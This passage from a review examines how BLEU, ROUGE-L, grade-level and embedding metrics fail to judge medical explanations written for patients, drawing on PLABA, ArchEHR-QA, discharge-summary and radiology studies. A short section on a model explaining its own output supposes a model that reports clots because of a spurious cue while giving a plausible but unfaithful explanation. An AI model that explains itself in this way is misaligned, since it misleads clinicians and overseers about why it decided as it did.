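Researchers have tried to control for length when comparing systems. Sun and colleagues divide each system's score by the score of random sentences with the same average length. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) recommends comparing only models whose outputs have similar lengths, and *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) kept only references of 95 to 105 words and asked its models for 100 words. These methods make the overlap scores fairer, but length also matters to patients. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* advises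 reporting length as a separate quality, which seems better for explanations.

### All three scores together

Here are all the scores for the two lung-clot texts. BLEU-4 uses no smoothing, and ROUGE-L is an F1 score that treats each text as a single sequence.

| Score | Text A (safe paraphrase) | Text B ("do not" missing) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL (lower is easier) | 3.3 | 2.2 | Text B |
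| BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.85 | Text B |
| ROUGE-L | 0.41 | 0.96 | Text B |

The three metrics agree here largely because Text B copies the reference. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L both count the copied words, so they measure the same overlap. FKGL doesn't use the reference, but the clinician who wrote it used short words and sentences, which Text B copies.

Agreement among these three measures would be stronger evidence if at least one could detect what the others miss. None of them can detect that the missing words reverse an instruction, so using all three protects a reader from this error no better than using one.

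The example was also built to be extreme. A language model would seldom reproduce a clinician's text exactly except for two crucial words. The table shows that a dangerous explanation can score better than a safe one on all three measures, but measuring how often this happens would require studies of real explanations that experts have checked.

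## What a clinician-written reference can and cannot stand for

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L treat one clinician's wording as the target. That is reasonable if another good clinician would have written something similar, and if the first clinician used the same information as the model and wrote for the same reader. Often at least one of these conditions fails. When the text is meant to explain a model's own output, the clinician's reasoning may also differ from how the model produced that output.

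### How much two writers overlap

*A dataset for plain language adaptation of biomedical abstracts* (Attal, Ondov and Demner-Fushman, 2023) describes PLABA, a collection of 750 medical abstracts that experts in medical informatics rewrote in plain language. The experts worked sentence by sentence and followed a shared guideline, with rules such as replacing "orthosis" with "brace", splitting long sentences and leaving out confidence intervals.

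When more than one person rewrote an abstract, the team used the most experienced writer's version as the reference and scored the others against it. BLEU-4 ranged from 0.068 to 0.241 and ROUGE-L from 0.259 to 0.469. Attal and colleagues attribute such differences to synonyms and to what each writer chose to explain, and note that two versions can both be accurate even when their similarity score is low.

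These figures help interpret a model's score. A competent second writer could get a BLEU-4 of 0.15 in PLABA, so the same score from a model doesn't necessarily indicate failure. Text A, the safe paraphrase in the lung-clot example, has a ROUGE-L of 0.41, which is also within the human range.

The PLABA writers worked from the same source, sentence by sentence. Two clinicians' explanations of a scan, each written from scratch, would probably overlap less, because nothing would make the clinicians cover the same points in the same order. A research team can measure this overlap for its own material by asking a second clinician to explain a sample of the cases, then scoring those explanations as if a model had written them, with the same software and settings.

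The other PLABA results show that scores can exceed the human range. Every score below comes from a comparison with human plain-language versions.

| Candidate | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's version | 0.068 to 0.241 | 0.259 to 0.469 |
| Four models trained on PLABA | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.44 |
| Two models not trained on it | 0.01 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| The original abstract, unchanged | 0.39 | 0.50 |

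The trained models scored higher than the human writers on BLEU-4, and the unchanged abstracts scored higher than the trained models on both BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. But the abstracts were the texts that needed rewriting, with a mean grade level of 15.8. They score well because the guideline let writers keep any sentence that was already understandable, so much of the original wording remains in the references.

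The trained models also stayed close to the abstracts, with a BLEU-4 of 0.50 to 0.61 against them. Their high scores did not mean better text. In explaining an abstract about radiotherapy for knee osteoarthritis with a Baker's cyst (a swelling behind the knee), one trained model changed the arthritis to "knee osteosarcoma", a bone cancer, and another wrote "a Bakty for a kyst".

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the abstracts could match any of several human versions where these existed, while a second writer had only one to match. Still, a score above the human range is a reason to check for copying, not a sign that the model explains better than people do. A score far below the range is also worth checking, because the two untrained models often wrote much less than the human writers, and BLEU-4 penalises short output heavily.

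### What the clinician knew and the model didn't

In the lung-clot example, the reference includes advice to take a blood thinner twice a day, but the model receives only a scan report, which wouldn't normally include a prescription. A model that reproduced only the reference's first sentence, because the report supported nothing more, would get a BLEU-4 of 0.22. A model that guessed the dose correctly would score higher, although it had no basis for the advice.

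In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for discharge summaries, which hospital doctors write when a patient leaves. They took 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Two models, the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B and the medical Med42-v2-70B, each wrote a summary from the notes made during the stay. The physician's summary served as the reference.

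The FairSumEval method uses another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, to split every summary into single facts. It then uses GPT-OSS to check whether the notes given to the summarising model fully support each fact, and whether the other summary also contains it.

The physicians' summaries contained 33,522 facts, and the notes supported only 18.8 per cent of them. The notes supported 65.4 per cent of the facts in Llama's summaries and 63.5 per cent of those in Med42's. A model that reported every supported fact in the reference and nothing else would therefore miss more than four fifths of the facts in the reference.

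Dua and colleagues then measured how far each generated summary agreed with the physician's, separately for supported and unsupported facts. For either kind, let $R$ and $G$ be the numbers of such facts in the reference and the generated summary. Let $M$ be the number of matches, averaged over the two directions of comparison. Then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{M}{R+G-M}$$

which is 0 if nothing matches and 1 if everything does. Across all admissions, Llama's summaries contained 2,091 of the 6,301 supported reference facts, and the references contained 3,240 of Llama's 6,814 supported facts. That makes $M$ 2,665.5 and the agreement 0.26. For unsupported facts, the same calculation gives 0.02.

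If ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measured how well a model summarises its source, they should rise with agreement on the supported facts. The table gives their Spearman correlations with both kinds of agreement across admissions.

| Metric and model | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, Llama | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| BLEU-4, Llama | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L, Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| BLEU-4, Med42 | −0.06 | 0.36 |

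Both metrics rose with agreement on content that the models had no evidence for. Two further models, Gemma and MedGemma, showed the same pattern. Unsupported facts make up most of the reference, so most of the wording available to match comes from them. Length may also contribute, because a short physician-written summary has fewer unsupported facts to miss and less text to match. Agreement and overlap can then rise together even if the generated summary is no better.

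An unsupported statement may still be correct, because the physician may have spoken to the patient, arranged follow-up that morning or drawn a conclusion that no earlier note states. The notes also excluded structured laboratory results and medication orders. For 86 admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the team kept only the earliest. This does not explain the low share of supported statements, which was even lower, at 14.3 per cent, in the 114 admissions with complete notes.

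The 18.8 per cent also depends on a model's judgements. Clinicians checked only 20 of the decisions about support and agreed with 19. In a larger check of 797 decisions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with 14 per cent of the "unsupported" labels and 10 per cent of the "supported" ones. If those rates held for all the physicians' facts, the supported share would be about 28 per cent, well above 18.8 but still a minority.

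The gap should be smaller when the clinician and the model work from the same text. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) introduces such a dataset, ArchEHR-QA, which pairs 134 questions from an online health forum with matching excerpts from hospital notes. Clinicians answered each question in about 75 words and had to use only what the excerpt stated. One answer, about a ruptured aorta, still adds that the patient will die without immediate repair, which is true but not in the excerpt.

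These references proved useful for ranking systems. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had medical students judge whether 28 systems' answers to 100 of the questions addressed what was asked. The ROUGE-1 ranking of the systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.44 with the students' ranking, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 72 of every 100 pairs of systems.

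The result depended on the reference. When the team instead used the question plus the most important sentences of the note, BLEU's correlation with the same judgements was −0.39, so systems with more overlap tended to be worse at answering. This is probably because many poorly rated answers repeated the note without addressing the question. But when the students judged whether answers used the evidence in the note, BLEU against the note correlated positively with their judgements, at 0.31 to 0.44. A clinician's answer can therefore stand for a response to the patient's question in a way that the medical record cannot, at least for comparing whole systems.

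### Who the reference was written for

Although patients and relatives asked the ArchEHR-QA questions, the guideline told clinicians to answer in a tone "suitable for a clinical audience" and said that lay language was not required. One person asked whether their 88-year-old mother had needed antibiotics in hospital. The clinician's answer begins "The patient was given antibiotics during her hospital stay because of a lung infection".

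A wrong reply can get a higher ROUGE-L against that sentence than a correct one, as two invented replies show. "Your mother got antibiotics because she had a lung infection" is correct and speaks to the person who asked, and it scores 0.42. "The patient was given antibiotics during her hospital stay because of a head injury" is wrong, but it scores 0.86. One of the 28 systems made a similar error, describing the antibiotics as a precaution after the head injury.

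Copying from clinical notes also raises scores when the references are written in clinical language. Soni and Demner-Fushman included a program that picked the note sentences most similar to the question and returned them unchanged. It got a BLEU of 6.7 out of 100 against the clinicians' answers, and only one of nine language-model set-ups scored higher.

A reference for colleagues can still be easier to read than generated text. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with the clinicians on 20 cases. The clinicians' answers had a mean grade level of 10.7 and the system's 13.9, although both sets averaged about 73 words per answer. The system's sentences were about two words longer, which accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 3.2-grade difference, and its longer words account for the rest.

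When the team added a step that rewrote the system's answers in the clinicians' style, the grade level fell to 12.5 and the answers moved closer to the reference, with the average of the automatic scores rising from 32.2 to 34.1 out of 100. But the clinicians' own answers are well above the sixth- to eighth-grade target for patients, and neither the clinicians nor the system ever used the word "you". Arvan and colleagues had no patients or clinicians rate the answers, and other systems may write differently.

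Radiology reports are a worse reference for explanations meant for patients. *X-ray Made Simple* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which fewer than 4 per cent of reports met an eighth-grade reading level. Reports also follow templates, so a generated report can match many stock phrases whatever the image shows.

To demonstrate the problem, the team selected pairs of sentences from chest X-ray reports, some with the same meaning in different words and others with different meanings in similar words. GPT-4o then translated all the sentences into lay language, and the team scored the pairs again.

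| Score and wording | Same meaning, different words | Different meaning, similar words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, professional | 0.066 | 0.312 |
| BLEU-4, lay | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| ROUGE-L, professional | 0.341 | 0.581 |
| ROUGE-L, lay | 0.383 | 0.250 |

The scores for the professional wording show little by themselves, because the team chose the pairs for their similar or different wording. Almost any rewording would also have brought the two groups' scores closer together. More interestingly, the order reversed in lay language, where sentences with the same meaning overlapped more than sentences with different meanings. Plain references may therefore make overlap scores more informative as well as suiting patients better.

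Templates can distort other metrics too. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on growing numbers of professional reports and scored its output by how many sentences were close in meaning to the reference. The version trained on 10,000 reports scored highest, but its reports were unusually similar to one another. The team concluded that it had learned to imitate the most common kind of report, one with normal findings. Because so many references are normal, a model can score well this way and still fail patients with abnormal scans.

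Using GPT-4o made it practical to produce 50,000 lay sentences, and people who checked a sample of 500 judged over 98 per cent of the translations correct. But the target then becomes GPT-4o's phrasing instead of a clinician's, as it did for NoteAid-Chatbot. Other documents that clinicians write for each other, such as a tumor board's treatment recommendations, would need similar translation before they could serve as references for explanations written for patients.

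### When a model explains its own output

Researchers often score a model's explanation for a finding against the reasons people gave for the same finding. Schuff and colleagues criticise this practice, and one of their test systems illustrates the problem.

One study used HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question from Wikipedia passages and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The systems included an artificial one, built to give random answers but always present the supporting sentences that people had chosen. Its explanations match the human ones perfectly but played no part in producing its answers.

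The same could happen with the lung clot. Suppose a model reports clots mainly because a scan came from the emergency department, where clots are more common. An explanation that describes a blockage in an artery will overlap well with the radiologist's, while one that names the emergency department will have almost no overlap, even though it would give the hospital a reason not to rely on the model. Training the model to raise its overlap score would favour the misleading explanation.

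Similarity to a clinician's reasons is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model. One approach that Schuff and colleagues list is to remove the part of the input that the explanation points to and see how the output changes. If the model still predicts a clot after researchers mask the artery, the artery was probably not the main basis for the prediction. The test isn't conclusive, because a masked image is unlike the model's usual input and may affect the output in other ways.

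Faithfulness matters most to people deciding whether to trust a model's finding. A patient whose doctor has already confirmed a clot benefits more from a correct account of the condition and its treatment than from the model's reasons.

### What better references would change

A guideline tested with patients would address the problem of audience. PLABA's guideline contains sensible rules, but the human-written versions still averaged grade 12.0, and Attal and colleagues report no test of whether patients understood them. Researchers could test patients' understanding of sample explanations and revise the guideline until most answered correctly. Overlap with references written to that guideline would then indicate similarity to a style that patients had been able to follow.

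The guideline could also specify what each explanation must cover and which information its writer may use. Clinicians need such rules because they disagree about content as well as wording. When clinicians reviewed the labels that marked note sentences as essential, supplementary or irrelevant to the ArchEHR-QA answers, they changed about 23 per cent of them. If a writer needs to add information that was unavailable to the model, marking it would let researchers exclude it from the comparison.

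Having several clinicians write references for each case would mainly help good explanations that use different words. Suppose a second clinician had explained the lung clot by writing, "There is a small blood clot in your left lung. Please keep taking your blood thinner morning and evening unless we tell you to stop." The table shows how adding this reference changes the scores. BLEU-4 is unsmoothed, and ROUGE-L uses the better of the two matches.

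| Text and metric | First reference only | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| Text A (safe paraphrase), BLEU-4 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Text A, ROUGE-L | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Text B ("do not" missing), BLEU-4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Text B, ROUGE-L | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The invented second reference shares a lot of wording with Text A, so the gain from a real one would often be smaller. In Chang and colleagues' study of chatbot answers, going from one strong reference to five raised BLEU's agreement with users by at most about two percentage points. Soni and Demner-Fushman used only one clinician's answer per question, so their results don't show how much a second would help with medical text. Several references would, however, let researchers score each clinician against the others, which would give every study a range of human scores.

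Text B's scores don't fall, because it still matches the first reference almost perfectly. Averaging ROUGE-L over the two references, instead of taking the better match, narrows the gap, but the dangerous Text B still scores higher, at 0.69 against 0.57 for Text A.

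## How well BLEU and ROUGE follow human ratings of explanations and clinical text

Most studies that correlate BLEU and ROUGE with human ratings have used texts other than explanations for patients. Some, mainly from 2021 and 2022, used explanations on non-medical subjects. Others used clinical documents, which doctors write mostly for each other.

### Explanations of diagrams, pictures and everyday facts

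In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 volunteers to explain three Bayesian networks in their own words. Bayesian networks are diagrams whose arrows show how some events make others more likely. One of the three linked burglaries and earthquakes to a house alarm. A second group of 56 non-experts rated explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. Explanations with top marks on both became the references.

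The team dropped explanations on which the raters were split, which left 142, and computed Spearman correlations between the metrics and the median ratings.

| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The embedding-based metrics BERTScore and BLEURT, which compare texts by numerical representations of meaning, correlated best with human ratings. Neither of BLEU-4's correlations was statistically significant.

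BLEU-4 probably did badly because the explanations were so short. A ten-word sentence seldom shares a run of four words with its reference, so both good and bad explanations tend to score zero. BLEU-2, which counts only runs of one and two words, reached 0.33 for informativeness. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" got 7 out of 7 for both informativeness and clarity, but its BLEU-4 was 0. A garbled explanation of another diagram, ending "cost then buys??", got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity, and its BLEU-4 was also 0. ROUGE-L scored the garbled explanation higher than the good one, at 0.24 compared with 0.12.

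Dropping the disputed explanations probably raised the correlations by leaving only the clearest cases. But the raters agreed only moderately even on those, and noisy ratings lower correlations.

People wrote all of these explanations, but *e-ViL* (2021) tested the metrics on explanations generated by four systems that answered questions about pictures. Online workers, usually three per explanation, judged whether each of 3,566 explanations justified the answer. The systems had answered correctly in every case, so the ratings concern only the explanations. The table gives Spearman correlations between the metrics and these ratings for each of the study's three picture collections.

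| Task | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about everyday photographs | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Deciding whether a sentence is true of a picture | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Questions about film scenes | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| All three together | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

On the combined data, BERTScore had the highest correlation with human ratings of ten metrics, at 0.29. For the film scenes, the correlations of BLEU and ROUGE-L were not statistically significant.

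The gap between photographs and film scenes may reflect how much the explanations can vary. Many photograph questions leave little choice of explanation. If the question is what a woman is doing and the answer is "surfing", almost everyone will mention a wave and a surfboard. The film questions call for guesses about people's motives, such as what one character would do if another gave him a bottle of wine, and people can justify an answer in many ways.

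Two good explanations can have different meanings. In an example from the paper, a girl in a picture is happy "because she has a big smile on her face" or "because her team just scored a goal". Either would justify the answer. If one is the reference, the other would score lower even on a metric that gave full credit for every paraphrase.

A single overall rating also doesn't show which quality a metric tracks. Li, Wu and colleagues (*Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, 2022) had three online workers rate grammar, sufficiency (whether the text explains why the answer is right) and conciseness separately. For explanations of common-sense questions, BLEU scores matched the grammar votes well but clearly differed from the votes on sufficiency and conciseness. BERTScore had the same problem to a lesser degree. The paper shows these results in a chart, without coefficients.

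The averages for whole systems cast doubt even on the link between BLEU-4 and grammar ratings. BottleSum, one of the six systems, extracts fragments from a longer text, with results such as "People. The inference is that the city is full of people. The." Such fragments can contain the right phrases without forming proper sentences. On the common-sense questions, BottleSum had the second-highest BLEU-4 but the worst ratings for both grammar and sufficiency. The system with the lowest BLEU-4 had the best grammar rating.

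Readers may also rate systems similarly despite large differences in BLEU. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, tested systems that decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain why. Online workers rated seven systems on 100 sentence pairs, with five ratings per output. The systems with the highest and lowest BLEU were 10.17 points apart on the 0–100 scale, but their ratings did not differ significantly on any of four qualities, including whether the explanation was correct.

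BLEU was of some use in this study. One system's explanations differed significantly in rated correctness from those of two others, and its BLEU score was about seven points higher than theirs. With 500 ratings per system, the study could also have missed smaller real differences. A more serious problem for BLEU is that the human-written explanations used as references ranked in the lower half on all four qualities. Getting closer to the references does not improve generated texts if the references are no better than those texts.

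### Notes that doctors had to correct

Clinical notes allow a more practical test, because researchers can measure how much work it takes a doctor to correct them. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, asked five general practitioners (GPs) to listen to 57 mock consultations. For each consultation, every GP corrected five notes, without being told that models had generated four of them and the consulting doctor had written the fifth. The GPs listed all incorrect statements and omissions, and software recorded how long the corrections took.

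On average, generated notes took 136 seconds to correct and contained 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions. The doctors' notes took 97 seconds and, in the GPs' view, contained 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions.

The team scored every note against three references. The table shows Spearman correlations with correction time, with signs set so that a positive number means better-scoring notes took less time to correct. The last column uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

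| Reference | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note by the consulting doctor | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GP's own jottings while listening | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Corrected version of the same note | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The first row matches the usual study design. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated with correction time at 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for the number of sentences in a note. The 0.38 may be too high because the team scored the consulting doctors' notes along with the generated ones. Those notes got perfect scores because they were compared with themselves, and they also took the least time to correct.

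The strong result in the last row has little practical use. A doctor has to correct the note before anyone can compute the score, and a note that needed few corrections is bound to resemble its corrected version.

Moramarco and colleagues also correlated the metrics with the two types of error. For this they averaged each metric's scores over all three references, which raises the correlations because one reference is the corrected note.

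| Metric | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.69 |

As their definitions suggest, precision followed incorrect statements more closely than recall did, and the reverse was true for omissions. A reader who sees only F1 can't tell whether a model tends to make incorrect statements or leave information out. Studies could report precision and recall separately without extra computation, since the software already calculates both. For incorrect statements, F1 and BLEU again correlated less strongly than the number of sentences did (0.52), presumably because longer notes contain more statements that could be wrong.

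### Where agreement was stronger

BLEU and ROUGE-L followed human ratings more closely for reports on dental scans. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD*, Wu, Niu and colleagues (2026) developed a model that writes reports on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the teeth and jaws. Novice, intermediate and senior radiologists reported on the same scans, both alone and by editing the model's drafts. Radiologists then ranked the reports and counted their errors, and clinicians from four dental specialties ranked and rated them from a treating clinician's point of view.

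| Experts' judgement | Spearman correlation with BLEU and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Omissions | −0.45 to −0.48 |
| Incorrect statements | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| Preference, radiologists | −0.34 to −0.39 |
| Preference, treating clinicians | −0.53 to −0.56 |
| Factual consistency, treating clinicians | −0.43 to −0.45 |
| Medical safety, treating clinicians | −0.45 to −0.48 |

Lower numbers are better on all of the experts' scales, so negative correlations mean agreement. In four of the six rows, including medical safety, agreement is stronger than BLEU-4 or ROUGE-L reached for explanations of diagrams or pictures, where the highest correlation was 0.40. If scores and omissions both roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of −0.48 means that the higher-scoring of two reports has fewer omissions about two thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. For incorrect statements, the figure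 is a little over 60 per cent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that BLEU and ROUGE-L are useful for quickly estimating preference and completeness, but that experts are still needed to judge correctness and safety. Average BLEU-4 was 0.07 for novices, 0.23 for intermediate radiologists, 0.30 for the model and 0.36 for senior radiologists, which put the model above the intermediate group. But radiologists rated the model's reports as less clinically useful than that group's, with scores of 2.91 and 2.42 on a scale where lower is better. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's template phrases matched the references without describing each lesion correctly. The metrics separated novices from seniors but were misleading about how the model compared with a qualified radiologist, which matters more to a hospital deciding whether to use it.

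In one competition, clinicians' ratings put the top six systems in exactly the same order as an average of automatic metrics did. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "Discharge Me!", in which 16 teams generated two sections of hospital discharge summaries, one recounting the patient's stay for other clinicians and the other giving the patient instructions for care at home. The organisers ranked the teams by the average of eight metrics over 250 cases, including BLEU-4, three versions of ROUGE and BERTScore. Six clinicians then rated text from the top six teams, with three clinicians per team. Two unrelated rankings of six teams would match by chance once in 720 times.

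Neither BLEU-4 nor ROUGE-L alone would have ranked the six teams as the clinicians did. The team UF-HOBI was third on BLEU-4 but fifth with the clinicians. Calculated from the published scores, the Spearman correlation with the clinicians' ranking is 0.70 for BLEU-4 and 0.81 for ROUGE-L. Both are high, but six teams are too few for a precise estimate.

The design of the ratings also favoured agreement with the metrics. The clinicians saw the reference beside each generated text and judged completeness by whether the text captured the reference's important information. They were therefore partly rating similarity to the reference, though in content rather than wording.

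The overall order also conceals a reversal. The clinicians placed the team aehrc first for the patient instructions and last for the account of the hospital stay. The published scores average each metric over both sections, so they can't show whether the metrics would have picked this up. A hospital that wanted a system only for patient instructions would have chosen differently from one that followed the overall ranking. (Grade level would not have helped it, since the team with the lowest FKGL came fifth with the clinicians for that section.)

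Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, found an even higher correlation for factuality. GPT-4, Claude 3 and the smaller Mistral-7B summarised groups of medical studies, and two experts with postgraduate degrees in biomedical subjects rated summaries on 27 topics. ROUGE-L recall correlated with their factuality ratings at 0.59 and BERTScore at 0.56. Several metrics designed specifically to check facts had lower correlations.

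This result does not transfer directly to scores against a clinician's reference, because Hsu and colleagues compared the summaries with the source documents. Their factuality rating probably also measured coverage as well as accuracy. The experts judged whether each summary accurately reflected the main claim of each of ten studies, and a summary that omits a study can hardly do that. This would explain why abstracts written by human reviewers had the lowest average factuality, at 2.30 out of 5, while the models' averages ranged from 2.62 to 3.27. It would also help explain why a recall score did so well.

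Four other experts compared pairs of summaries and preferred the human-written abstract only 20 per cent of the time. Across the summaries, neither factuality nor coverage correlated with preference, clarity or ease of understanding. A metric can therefore match expert ratings of one quality but not another, so a study that cites a metric's "correlation with human judgement" should specify which judgement it means.

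### Why the results differ so much

Overlap works best when there are few good ways to say something. Scan reports rely on standard phrases, so unusual wording often means unusual content. The extreme case is an explanation that only quotes. In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) had models explain why a post suggested depression by copying phrases from it, such as "hate myself", partly so that they could measure quality by overlap with phrases that people had marked. The low overlap between different people's versions in the PLABA collection suggests that an explanation written freely for a patient is close to the opposite extreme.

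In both the consultation notes and the dental reports, BLEU and ROUGE-L followed omissions more closely than incorrect statements. An omission usually removes a whole phrase or sentence, while an incorrect statement may differ from the truth by one word, such as "right" for "left" in the lung-clot example.

Correlations with error counts can also hide how a metric handles the worst errors. The GPs marked which errors were critical, but the published correlations use the total number of errors, so a dangerous error counts the same as a trivial one. A metric could correlate well with that total by tracking the many minor omissions, even if it missed every reversed instruction.

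Finally, correlations are higher when the texts differ widely in quality. The dental study covered everything from trainees' reports to those of senior specialists. A study that compares several good models has less variation to work with, so the same metric will correlate less well. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the size of the drop follows from

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

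where $r$ is the Pearson correlation in the varied group, $u$ is the spread of metric scores in the narrower group divided by their spread in the varied group, and $r'$ is the correlation to expect in the narrower group. A correlation of 0.45 falls to 0.24 if the spread is half as large. Researchers who cite a correlation from an earlier study to justify a metric should therefore check whether their own texts vary as much.

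Explanations for patients are hard to judge with overlap scores for all of these reasons. They have many acceptable wordings, their worst errors can be as small as a missing "not", and researchers often want to compare models that all write well. An overlap score may still help find a model that is well ahead of the rest. In "Discharge Me!", the team clinicians rated clearly best also came first on BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. But an overlap score is poor evidence for choosing between two close models, and it can't show that a particular explanation is safe to send.

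### Whether embedding-based metrics solve the problem

Embedding-based metrics address one of these difficulties, the variety of wording. BERTScore uses the language model BERT to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. If $x_i$ are the vectors of the reference's $m$ words and $y_j$ those of the candidate's $n$ words, all scaled to length 1, then

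$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \; x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \; x_i \cdot y_j$$

The product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity of two words, which is 1 when their vectors are identical. BERTScore usually means the F1 of $P$ and $R$. It would give Text A, the safe paraphrase of the lung-clot reference, substantial credit for writing "little" instead of "small", while BLEU and ROUGE-L give none. BLEURT also builds on BERT, but its developers trained it further to make its scores resemble human ratings.

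BERTScore beat BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L for the explanations of diagrams and for all three collections of pictures, and it beat BLEU and ROUGE-L for the consultation notes scored against the consulting doctor's version. Its gains over ROUGE-L were modest, from about 0.03 to 0.12. Its highest correlation in those comparisons was 0.50, for the consultation notes, where the Levenshtein distance did better even though it does not measure meaning. In Hsu and colleagues' study, BERTScore was slightly behind ROUGE-L recall. BLEURT did no better than BLEU at predicting the ratings of the seven systems that explained sentence pairs. Two of those systems differed by 0.31 in BLEURT score but did not differ significantly in any rating.

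BERTScore can also fail on individual texts. One explanation in Clinciu and colleagues' collection, about how harvests and subsidies affect what people buy, got 7 out of 7 for both informativeness and clarity. Its BERTScore was 0.20, the same as that of the garbled "cost then buys??" explanation of the same diagram. BLEURT scored the clear explanation higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.30 for the garbled one.

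The missing "do not" remains a problem. All 23 words of Text B also occur in the reference. If these words match perfectly and the reference's "do" and "not" match nothing, precision is 1, recall is 23/25 and F1 is 0.96, the same as ROUGE-L. In practice, partial matches for the two missing words would raise the score, and the changed context would slightly lower the other matches. Text A could score higher only if its words matched those of the reference almost perfectly on average, which is unlikely when more than half of them are different. Levenshtein distance also fails, because deleting "do not" changes only seven characters, counting spaces, while Text A is dozens of changes away from the reference.

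Matching medical concepts instead of words did not help either. Moramarco and colleagues tested a metric that extracts medical terms from both texts, maps them to a standard clinical vocabulary and measures how many the texts share. Its correlation with correction time was 0.33 when the consulting doctor's note was the reference, lower than BLEU's 0.38. A metric that compares lists of terms would tend to treat "fever" and "no fever" alike.

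A team that prefers BERTScore or BLEURT can test for this weakness before relying on the scores. It could take a few dozen references, copy each one with a negation removed or a dose changed, and have a clinician write a safe paraphrase of each original. If the altered copies regularly score higher than the paraphrases, the team can't trust the metric to catch those errors in its own material.

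## How experts rate explanations and how far the ratings can be trusted

When researchers correlate a metric with human ratings, they treat the ratings as the standard. But raters disagree, and they are sometimes asked about things they cannot judge well. So a low correlation can come from poor ratings as well as a poor metric.

### How researchers collect ratings

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5. The raters did not know which model had written each answer, so their opinions of a company could not affect the scores. The three answers to each question appeared in random order, so no model gained from always coming first.

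The instructions also defined each quality and gave examples. For ease of understanding, the example of an unclear sentence was "Your cardiac preload is likely reduced, impairing ventricular filling". Examples help because people interpret the same number differently. Describing every point on the scale helps more, for instance by saying that 2 for completeness means the text omits something that could change treatment. Raters can also practise on a few texts and discuss their differences before they start.

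Some raters are stricter than others. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, adjusted for this by subtracting each clinician's average from their scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. The adjustment also removes a real difference in quality if one clinician happened to get worse texts.

Two qualified raters can also give very different impressions of the same models. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiology fellows rated five models' summaries without knowing which model wrote them. The two best models' lead was barely significant in one fellow's ratings (p just under 0.05) but highly significant in the other's (p below 10<sup>−20</sup>).

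Instead of scoring texts on a numerical scale, raters can choose the better of two. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, 2026) had emergency physicians compare a model's summary with a physician's for 99 patient visits. Tran, Yao and colleagues (*MedReadCtrl*, 2025) trained a model to write at a requested reading level. Experts preferred its text to GPT-4's in 71.7 per cent of comparisons and preferred GPT-4's in 23.3 per cent. A rater's strictness doesn't matter in a comparison, but the preferred text may still be unsafe.

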